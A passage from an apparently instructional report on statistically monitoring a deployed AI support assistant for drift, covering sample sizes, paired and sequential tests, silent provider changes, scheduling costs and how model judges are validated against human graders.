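The formula is known as the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 independent outputs without a failure, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single night of 50 outputs without a failure only shows that the rate is below about 6%. To show with the same confidence that a serious mistake occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs, the shop would need 30,000 outputs without one.

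Six perfect nights also produce 300 outputs, but from the same 50 prompts. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in a test set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Six perfect nights put an upper limit of about 1% on the average failure rate for the shop's 50 questions. They are much weaker evidence about the questions customers will ask, and running the same 50 for another year would not change that.

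Finding a moderate fall in the pass rate also takes more outputs than most teams run. Suppose the pass rate falls from 95% to 90%, and the shop wants an 80% chance of noticing (the *power* of the test) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. A standard approximation gives the number of independent outputs it needs from each of the two runs:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.95\times0.05+0.90\times0.10)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

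The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The required number of outputs falls to about 340 if the shop looks only for deterioration, as Bhardwaj does. With 50 outputs per run, the pass rate would have to drop from 95% to about 76% for the shop to have the same 80% chance of noticing.

Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", in addition to pass and fail. The software calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate and gives a pass or fail only if the whole interval lies on one side of the target. With a target of 85%, 45 passes out of 50 are inconclusive, because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The same 90% pass rate over 200 outputs is enough for a pass. Collecting enough outputs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check for complex agents that cost $5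 to $15 a run. Cost is not a good reason to run too few tests on a support assistant that answers for a fraction of a cent.

### Comparing the same prompts across runs

The figure of 430 assumes that the two runs are unrelated samples, but the shop sends the same prompts every night. Easy prompts that pass on both nights and hard ones that fail on both don't help show whether the assistant has changed, so McNemar's test (1947) uses only the prompts whose verdict differs between the runs.

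When the shop's passes fell from 47 to 43, six cases had started failing and two had started passing. If the assistant had not changed, each of these eight cases would have been equally likely to move in either direction. The probability of six or more getting worse would then be 37/256, or 14%, so the drop is weak evidence of a decline. With so few cases, reading the failures was much more informative than testing the totals, because it showed that four of the six had a single real cause, the new returns policy.

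The test is more useful on large suites. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this one-sided version to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it less accurate. If a model gets half its answers right and one verdict in ten changes between versions, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. With the pairing, the paper could attribute a drop of only 0.79 percentage points in a compressed Llama model's accuracy to a real decline. For the shop's fall from 95% to 90%, pairing would reduce the number of prompts needed from about 430 to about 280 if 7% of cases started failing and 2% started passing.

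Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions whose verdict is unlikely to change, since they add cost but no evidence. This makes sense for detecting a general loss of quality, but it would be a poor rule for the shop's refusal cases. Those may pass every night for a year, but they are there to catch even a single disclosure of another customer's address.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of software-repair agents, points out that McNemar's test takes each verdict as fixed. The test therefore does not show how much a repeated run would differ, so the study repeated many of its runs. Repetition can also make the comparison much more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that when two models answer the same questions, the variation between a model's answers to one question is usually larger than the variation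 caused by the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averages over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The shop can measure random variation by running the suite twice on a day when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls this a null test. In the paper's test, 40 model set-ups each answered the same 180 prompts about self-interested behaviour twice, and the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Results for one unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. An alarm limit of 2 points would have been useless there, because random variation alone would often have exceeded it.

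When the same study finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed. This is good practice for a nightly report too, because "no significant change" after 50 outputs is compatible with a serious decline, and a manager who reads only those words will probably take them for good news.

### Why similar prompts count as fewer

The 180 prompts in that study were 30 questions in six wordings each. If a model misunderstands a question in one wording, it will often misunderstand the others, so six wordings provide less evidence than six separate questions. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

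$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $m$ is the number of wordings per question, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for different wordings of the same question. If the shop's 50 cases were ten questions in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 50/3, or about 17, independent cases. With a correlation of 1, they would count as ten.

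Repeated outputs from one prompt are not independent when the aim is to estimate performance on other questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that account for this can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a factor of three means that 450 outputs give only as much precision as 50 independent ones.

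*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats its 30 questions as the sample. Its test could reliably detect changes as small as about 3 points on a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. On models that did so less often, the change had to be at least about 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting changes half as large would take four times as many questions, and adding more wordings of the existing questions would help much less.

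Similar prompts are still useful because they can reveal a fault in one topic. In simulations from *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, while separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same budget. The shop's 20 returns cases are partly redundant as a measure of the whole assistant, but they are a reasonable sample of how it handles returns.

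### Testing every night

A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable for a test that runs once. If the test runs every night on an unchanged system, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is 51%, and there will be about 18 false alarms in a year. Running many tests on the same night also makes a false alarm more likely.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 cases each must meet a threshold of 0.1%. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses it because the study looks for changes in a model by comparing many features of its writing, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, and with enough features, one will differ by chance. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni version, which gives the same protection but misses fewer real changes. The correction also matters when a team chooses between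 candidate models, since comparing six models with one another takes 15 comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Monitoring that never ends has no fixed number of tests, so the significance threshold can't be divided by that number to correct for repeated testing. Li simulated the common practice of rerunning an ordinary significance test on the most recent results each time a new one arrives. It gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. An "anytime-valid" test, which controls the false alarm rate however often someone checks the results, gave one on about 3%.

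The shop's sequential score shows how such a test can work. For a healthy case, the average effect of one more output on the score is

$$0.02 \times 15 + 0.98 \times 0.714 \approx 1$$

A healthy case's score is like a gambler's money in a fair game, with no tendency to grow. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000. A healthy case therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching the alarm level, and the chance that at least one of 50 healthy cases reaches it is at most 5%.

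If the software resets the scores every night, though, the 5% applies to each night separately. To keep the risk at 5% for a whole year, the shop could raise the alarm level from 1,000 to 365,000. Healthy cases would need almost no extra runs, since seven passes in a row still clear them. A case that has fallen to 70% would need roughly 20 runs on average instead of 12.

Other designs raise fewer false alarms but react later. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as detecting when results shift from their baseline, with as little delay as possible and limits on false alarms. If the shop carried its scores over from night to night, it would use all the evidence, but after a month of passes a score would be so close to zero that a damaged case would need many failures to raise it.

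### Counting changed decisions

All these methods start from passes and fails. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a behavioural drift statistic that needs no verdict on whether an answer is right. It compares what two consecutive versions of a system decide to do with the same request:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the mix of requests the system receives in use, and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. $D$ is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome for the same request. A team estimates $D$ as the share of its regression tests on which the types differ.

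Suppose a new version of the shop's assistant hands over two customers whom the old version would have answered, and answers three whom the old version would have handed over. Five of the 50 outcomes have changed, so $D$ is 10%. The pass rate might be the same for both versions, so without $D$ the shop might not notice that the assistant now handles more requests without a person. Abbas and colleagues stress that a change is not necessarily a failure, but these five requests are the ones to inspect.

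The formula assumes that each version always produces the same outcome for a given request, so it ignores random variation. If the assistant answers a certain request 98% of the time and hands it over 2% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or 3.9%, of the time. Across 50 such requests, about two outcomes would differ even though nothing had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites two comparisons in which Chen and colleagues put the same questions twice to the same version of ChatGPT's models. The answers differed 2.8% of the time in one comparison and 7.0% in the other. Kübler and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal to count changed verdicts because it also ignores random variation. The shop should therefore first calculate $D$ between two runs of the old version, and treat only the excess over that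 value as a sign of change.

The regression tests may also be a poor match for real requests. Refusal cases make up 16% of the shop's suite but perhaps 1% of its customers' messages. If the new version changes only how it handles refusal cases, the estimate of $D$ will be much too high as a measure of how many customers notice.

The statistic also cannot detect a change in what an answer says if the type of outcome stays the same. If the old version tells the customer with the five-week-old kettle that her return period has ended, and the new version promises her a refund without issuing one, both outcomes count as answers, so $D$ does not change. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside tests of correctness.

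## Why behaviour changes, and what a schedule detects

The shop can use statistics to detect that its assistant has changed, but not to find out why. The shop makes some changes itself and can test them before customers see them. The provider makes others, sometimes without telling anyone.

### Which changes an operator can see coming

| What changes | Example | Can the shop see it coming? |
|---|---|---|
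| Model version | The provider retires the model the shop rents | Usually, because providers announce retirements |
| How the provider runs the model | New hardware, software or routing between servers | Rarely |
| Prompt | A developer adds an instruction to keep answers short | Yes |
| Documents | A colleague uploads a new returns policy | Yes, if the colleague tells the developers |
| Tools | The order lookup starts returning dates in a new format | Yes if the shop runs the tool, not always if another company does |

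*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for company AI systems, contrasts announced retirements with quiet updates to a hosted model. In its example, a travel assistant has recommended non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, but sometimes ignores the instruction after a quiet update. No error appears, and user satisfaction falls for weeks before anyone finds the pattern. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures of AI systems, puts the time to detect such an update at between 24 hours and several weeks. It also counts changes in what users ask as a cause of drift. A fixed test suite cannot detect those changes, because its prompts stay the same.

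Many providers let customers choose a dated version of a model. This protects them from upgrades, but not from changes in how the provider runs that version. The two are easy to confuse. In 2023, the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell. *Test Before You Deploy* describes this as happening "without any version change", but the study that measured the fall compared separate March and June versions.

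According to *AI Assurance*, changing the model and the prompt together carries the highest risk, and a team should test each change separately first. In April 2024, GitLab's staff suspected the new model before noticing that the prompt had changed too. The shop could run its suite on the new model with the old prompt, then with the new prompt. If passes fall from 47 to 40 and then rise to 46, the new model caused a net loss of seven passes and the new prompt a net gain of six. Testing the changes separately isn't always possible, since a new model may need its instructions in a different form.

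### A function that failed the next day

*Test Before You Deploy* reports what may be a small example of a silent change. Its researchers wrote 25 prompts asking Claude models for code or structured data, and ran each one three to five times by hand on the chat website. When asked for a function that works with a database, Claude Sonnet 4 produced code that passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. The newer Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure.

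Chance is at least as good an explanation. The paper also reports that some identical prompts passed every check in one run and failed in another. Suppose the model's function passes 90% of the time and nothing ever changes. The chance that four outputs all pass on Monday and at least one of four fails on Tuesday is

$$0.9^4 \times (1-0.9^4) \approx 0.23$$

The stable results from Sonnet 4.5 do not help much, because a different model may be better at this task. Fifty more runs on Tuesday would have given a good estimate of Tuesday's pass probability, but nobody can collect more outputs from Monday. This is a strong reason to test on a schedule, which builds a baseline before anyone suspects a change.

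The trial is more useful as a demonstration of testing by category. Results for database and authentication tasks were fairly stable across Claude models, while results for structured data varied more. In one case Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and in another Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra fields. A single case shows that such failures happen but not how often, since even five clean runs of a prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

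The paper proposes that teams set a separate target for each category and block any update that misses a target. Its example requires a pass rate above 95% for database code, perfect formatting for structured data and no security violations. The paper describes the thresholds in its own trial as intuitive, and raises the question of how many runs a team needs before it can rely on a result.

### Testing only for change

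A team can look for silent changes in the rented model by testing it without the shop's prompt or documents and comparing its output with earlier output. Nobody has to decide what a good answer would be. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the one-letter prompt "x" for this kind of test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

Along with a reply, some providers return the logarithms of the model's 5 to 20 highest probabilities for the first token. The software sends "x" several times and averages the log-probability of each token. It then compares the averages from two periods, $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$, across all $k$ tokens it has seen:

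$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

Suppose the average for "Hello" falls from −0.5 to −0.7 (a probability of 61% falling to 50%) and the average for "Hi" rises from −1.6 to −1.2 (20% rising to 30%). The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so $S$ is 0.3.

Log-probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so $S$ is rarely zero. To find out how large it gets by chance, the software pools the results from both periods, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates $S$. If almost none of these values are as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

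One letter is enough because most modifications alter numbers throughout the model, which shifts its probabilities even on an irrelevant prompt. In tests on five small models, the method could detect one extra training step. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for a method that compares longer replies and $332 for one that asks 100 algebra questions. The cheapest method was also the most accurate. Given a changed and an unchanged model, it scored the changed one higher about 92% of the time, compared with 67% and 88% for the other two.

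Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer a model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were to models whose files are public. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are unconfirmed, but the threshold was strict because $S$ had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

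Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. It finds prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, replies to such a prompt sometimes start with one token and sometimes with the other, and even a tiny change to the model can make one of them disappear. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice in the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

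Both methods compare a model with its own past, so they cannot reveal that a provider has served the wrong model from the start. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the hosted model with a genuine copy that the tester runs. This works only for models whose developers publish the weights.

For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the tester collects one reply from the provider and 100 from the genuine copy. The software scores each reply by how far down the genuine copy's list of likely tokens its words tend to appear, then ranks the provider's reply among the 100 genuine ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, and about ten of the provider's 100 replies should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 30 fall in the tenth with the most unlikely words, the provider is probably running something else. A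 standard statistical test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent anything from none to all of their requests to a substitute model. Averaged over that range, the test detected hidden prompts meant to disable a model's safety limits at least 86% of the time. On general conversation, it detected models compressed to 4 bits per number 39% to 64% of the time, but those compressed to 8 bits only 5% to 13%. Since the test has a 5% false alarm rate, it mostly cannot detect the milder compression.

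### A changed model need not be worse

A change test cannot measure whether customers are worse off. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, a rival method that compares replies character by character detected a difference in every trial. The provider was leaving out a space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, the detection rate fell to 21%. A missing space could break a program that relies on it, but few customers reading the answer would notice.

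*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares embeddings of replies to a fixed set of prompts. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm gave no evidence that the answers had become worse, since a test without expected outputs would raise the same alarm if a provider improved its model.

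The assistant can also get much worse while the model stays the same, for example because someone deletes a policy document. A change test is therefore most useful as a lightweight trigger for the shop's full suite, which can show whether any answers have become unacceptable.

This works poorly with an unstable provider. In November 2025, almost every check of the Kimi K2 model hosted by DeepInfra triggered an alarm, so a DeepInfra customer would have been running the full suite all the time. The same model hosted by its developer, Moonshot, triggered no alarms.

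### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Even a provider can damage its own service without noticing. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three bugs in the systems that run Claude. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

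The other two bugs arrived on 25 and 26 August. A faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. New code for picking words exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable word. Anthropic fixed or rolled back most of the faults between 2 and 12 September.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial releases to small groups. It says the evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also too noisy, and Anthropic did not run them continuously on the servers that answered customers. Users complained, but each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

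By a rough calculation, the routing error would have been hard to detect in its first weeks. If a normal request passes a test 98% of the time and a misrouted one 70%, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall pass rate only from 98% to 97.8%. Detecting that fall would take about 65,000 outputs per run, by the same formula that gave 430 for a fall from 95% to 90%. With 16% misrouted, the pass rate falls to 93.5%, and about 310 outputs are enough.

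The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request reached the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. A test program could therefore get all its answers from healthy servers while some customers repeatedly got bad answers. Starting every test case in a new session might help, but running quality evaluations continuously on the production systems, as Anthropic chose to do, is a surer remedy. Anthropic also developed more sensitive evaluations and added a test for unexpected characters.

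Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026 with changes it made deliberately. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that staff added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, to make the company's programming assistant less wordy. Weeks of testing showed no regression, but when staff later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a drop of 3%.

Another change was meant to delete the assistant's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn. A scheduled suite would miss this however often it ran, unless one of its test cases included a pause of more than an hour.

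### PRISM's daily tests and repairs

*PRISM*, by two employees of the chatbot company Yellow.ai, describes a system that repairs the prompt in response to failures. An operator describes in plain language what an agent must do. A language model turns the description into test cases, each with a script of customer messages, a list of criteria and prepared replies from the agent's tools. One criterion might be that the agent looks up the customer's product before asking why she wants to cancel. Operators then edit the tests. They reported that the generated tests covered 91% of the scenarios they would have written themselves.

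The software sends the agent each script one message at a time. When the agent calls a tool, the software returns the prepared reply instead of contacting the real system. A model judge then reads the conversation and the log of tool calls, and the case passes only if it meets every criterion.

After a failure, a model looks for the part of the prompt that caused it and rewrites only that part. Rewriting the whole prompt often fixed one test and broke others. The cycle repeats until every test passes or it reaches a limit, normally ten rounds. Once the agent is in use, PRISM reruns its suite every day. If a test that used to pass fails, PRISM prepares a new prompt for the operator to review.

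Yellow.ai tried this on 35 agents with an average of 52 test cases each. PRISM made 735 daily runs over three weeks, and 728 found no failures. The other seven found failures in four agents, and PRISM repaired each within 24 hours. The paper concludes that PRISM achieves "99% production reliability" and detects drift within a day.

The 99% is the share of daily test runs without a failure. The runs involved no real customers, so the figure does not show that 99% of customers' conversations went well. It also depends on the number of tests in the suite. If every test had the same small chance of failing, an agent with 147 tests would have about 12 times as many failed runs as one with 12 tests, even if both served customers equally well.

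The seven failures may not have been drift. The daily runs included about 38,600 tests, so a random failure rate of 1 in 5,500 would produce about seven failures. PRISM set the temperature to zero, but as the Feynman experiment showed, that does not remove all variation. The failures affected four agents, whereas seven random failures would usually affect six or seven. But a few borderline test cases could explain that concentration as well as drift could. The paper also counts ordinary sampling variation as a cause of drift, so a chance failure is a drift event under its definition.

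The successful repairs are weak evidence for the same reason. A test that failed by chance would probably pass on the next run, whatever PRISM did to the prompt. Rerunning each failed test 20 times with the old prompt would have shown which failures were real. The paper reports no such reruns, and without them an operator may approve changes to a prompt that had nothing wrong with it.

GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the judge. If OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1, both could change at once, and a failure might come from a stricter judge rather than a worse agent. Yellow.ai could have checked this by having the judge regrade some stored conversations. If the verdicts had changed, the judge would have been at least part of the cause.

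The 99% is also hard to reconcile with the report that only 97% of the agents ever passed all their tests, which means that one of the 35 never did. If that agent had failed at least one test every day, it alone would have produced 21 failed runs, three times the total reported. Yellow.ai may have dropped the failing tests or counted only new failures, but the paper gives no explanation.

PRISM can also miss changes in the tools an agent uses, because its tests rely on prepared tool replies. If a billing system starts returning dates in a new format, the real agent may fail while every test still passes. The clearer benefit is speed, as the median time to produce a prompt fell from 2.1 days to 27 minutes. The two times have different endpoints, though, because the manual process ended when an engineer was satisfied and the automated one ended when the tests passed.

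### Fixed times and triggers

For the shop's own changes, it is better to run the suite with each change than at a fixed time, because the suite can run before customers see the change and staff know what to suspect if it fails. If uploading the new returns policy had triggered the suite, the four outdated test cases would have failed that afternoon, while the colleague who uploaded it was there to explain. After its problems in 2026, Anthropic decided to run a broad suite for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

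The shop still needs scheduled runs to catch silent changes and events that nobody thought to connect to the suite. Answers can also vary with server load, so the time of day can matter. A suite that always runs at two in the morning tests the assistant when few customers are using it, so the shop would do better to vary the time or spread the tests over the day.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

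Suppose the suite runs every $T$ days, and each run has a chance $p$ of detecting a certain fault. The fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two runs, so the average wait for the next run is $T/2$. The average number of runs needed to detect the fault is $1/p$. The first of these comes at the end of the initial wait, and each of the other $1/p - 1$ adds a full interval. The mean delay is therefore

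$$D = \frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

The majority rule, which runs each case five times, has a 16.3% chance each night of detecting a case whose pass rate has fallen to 70%. With nightly runs, the mean delay is 0.5 + (6.13 − 1), or about 5.6 days. If 40 customers a day ask the question that the case covers, about 68 of them get a bad answer before the alarm goes off.

The table compares the cost of different rules and schedules, assuming that each output costs half a cent, including the check.

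| Rule | Schedule | Outputs a year | Cost a year | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs per case, alarm on three or more failures | Nightly | 91,000 | $456 | 5.6 days |
| Five runs per case, alarm on three or more failures | Weekly | 13,000 | $65 | 39 days |
| One run per case, then 20 reruns of each failure | Nightly | 26,000 | $128 | 3.0 days |
| Sequential test | Nightly | 157,000 | $785 | at most 0.6 days |
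| Sequential test | Weekly | 22,000 | $112 | at most 4.3 days |

A weekly sequential test detects this fault sooner on average than a nightly majority vote, at a quarter of the cost, so a team that wants faster detection should consider improving the test before running it more often. Running the majority vote every hour would cut the mean delay to 5.6 hours, but it would cost 24 times as much as running it nightly and raise a false alarm about every 11 days.

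The formula assumes that the fault lasts until a run detects it. Anthropic's stray-character fault affected its Opus models for only four days, from 25 to 28 August. Four nightly runs, each with a 16.3% chance of detecting such a fault, would have had about an even chance of detecting it before it disappeared. The formula also assumes that each run is independent, but some monitors accumulate evidence across runs. In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected most changes at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. If it also needed 18 checks when run daily, it would take more than two weeks to detect the same change.

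The best interval depends on what a run costs and how much harm a fault does. If a run costs $c$, and the system develops $f$ faults a year that each do $h$ worth of damage per day, the total yearly cost is

$$\frac{365\,c}{T} + f\,h\,T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first part falls as the interval gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{365\,c}{f\,h\,(1/p-1/2)}}$$

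With the rule that reruns failures, a night's testing costs the shop about $0.35. If the shop expects four faults a year, each costing $20 a day in mistaken refunds and lost customers, the best interval between tests is about 18 hours, so nightly testing is close to ideal.

For a complex agent that costs $10 per output, the same rule costs $700 a run, and the best interval between runs is about 33 days. If a fault does $2,000 of damage a day instead of $20, the interval shrinks to about three days. An hourly change test between these runs costs a few dollars a year and is well worth having, although it can detect only changes to the model itself.

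## How a model judge grades, and how its agreement with people is measured

Every schedule depends on the check being right, and when the meaning of a reply matters, that check is often a model judge.

### What the judge receives and returns

For each test case, software sends the judge a grading instruction, the customer's message and the assistant's reply. For the five-week-old kettle, under the original 30-day policy, the shop's instruction might read:

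> Grade the attached reply from our support assistant. It passes only if it meets both criteria:
>
> 1. It tells the customer that the 30-day return period has ended.
> 2. It does not promise a refund.
>
> Ignore length and tone. First explain your decision in at most 50 words, quoting the words you based it on. Then give one verdict: "pass", "fail" or "unknown".

Suppose the reply is "The 30 days are over, but I'll refund you anyway." The judge should return a short record with an explanation (the reply meets the first criterion but promises a refund) and the verdict "fail". Software reads the verdict, and the explanation helps the employee who reviews the failures in the morning.

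The judge writes its explanation before its verdict because a language model writes one word at a time, so a verdict at the start cannot draw on reasoning that comes later. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tried both orders and found that putting the verdict first gave slightly worse results on average, especially with small models. A few of their judges also invented verdicts, answering "somewhat_similar" when the only options were "similar" and "not_similar". The shop's software should send any such verdict to a person instead of counting it as a pass.

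A model judge needs specific criteria. Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments, and OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends giving the judge tasks such as classifying an answer or scoring it against specific criteria.

### One answer, a reference answer or two answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three grading methods. The kettle instruction is an example of *single-answer grading*. In *reference-guided grading*, the judge also receives a correct answer. In *pairwise comparison*, it receives two answers and chooses the better one or declares a tie.

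Giving the judge a reference answer can greatly reduce its errors. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. It could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers misled it. When GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and was then given it as a reference, the failures fell to 3 in 20. The shop can similarly attach the relevant passage of its returns policy, which the judge would not otherwise have.

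Pairwise comparison is useful for choosing between two models or comparing a new prompt with the old one. It is less suitable as a nightly check because the better of two replies may still be unacceptable, for example when both wrongly promise a refund for the old kettle.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

People test a judge by grading a sample of the same outputs and comparing verdicts. *Raw agreement* is the share of outputs on which they and the judge agree. It can be misleading when most outputs are good. If 47 of the shop's 50 replies are acceptable, a judge that passes everything has a raw agreement of 94% but misses all three unacceptable replies.

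*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people gave their verdicts independently, each passing and failing outputs at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

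In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and people graded the same answers with the official answer in front of them.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The raw agreement is 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%. By chance, both would choose "correct" 0.621 × 0.720 = 44.7% of the time and "incorrect" 0.379 × 0.280 = 10.6% of the time, so $p_e$ is 55.3%. Kappa is therefore

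$$\kappa = \frac{0.883 - 0.553}{1 - 0.553} \approx 0.74$$

On a widely used scale, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement and a higher one as "almost perfect". The judge that passes all 50 of the shop's replies has a kappa of 0, because $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 94%.

Kappa treats wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers alike. The legal judge was too strict, mostly because it rejected answers that were right but lacked detail. *BLUEX v2* (2026) tested a judge on answers to Brazilian university entrance exams and found it slightly lenient, which the paper considers preferable to strictness in a benchmark for ranking models. In a nightly test, leniency would hide faults, so the shop should look at the whole table as well as at kappa.

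Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. On 50 good and 50 bad answers, its raw agreement is 92.5% and its kappa is 0.85. On the shop's usual mix, with 94% good answers, raw agreement rises to 94.7% but kappa falls to 0.64. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, so it makes sense to compare two judges' kappas only on the same answers.

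### People disagree too

A judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2*, two reviewers applied the rubric to 200 items and agreed on 94.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. The judge agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64), so it still had some room to improve.

In *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German legal problems, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The judge's pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60 with the reviewers' average marks. If the shop's graders disagreed this much, rewriting the expected outputs would help more than looking for a better judge.

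*BenGER* also found that the judge did worse on solutions written by models. Its correlation with human marks for the correctness of the result fell from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.62 on model-written ones. The shop should therefore validate its judge on the assistant's own replies, not on examples staff wrote.

Results also vary between tasks in the same field, so an organisation can't assume that a figure from someone else's task applies to its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that raw agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. The median kappa in ten studies was 0.78.

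### Repeatability and position bias

*Test-retest reliability* is how consistently a judge grades the same outputs when it grades them again. If a judge changes its verdict on 2% of outputs, about one of the shop's 50 results will change each night even if the assistant's replies stay the same. The shop can measure the judge's reliability by regrading a set of stored replies.

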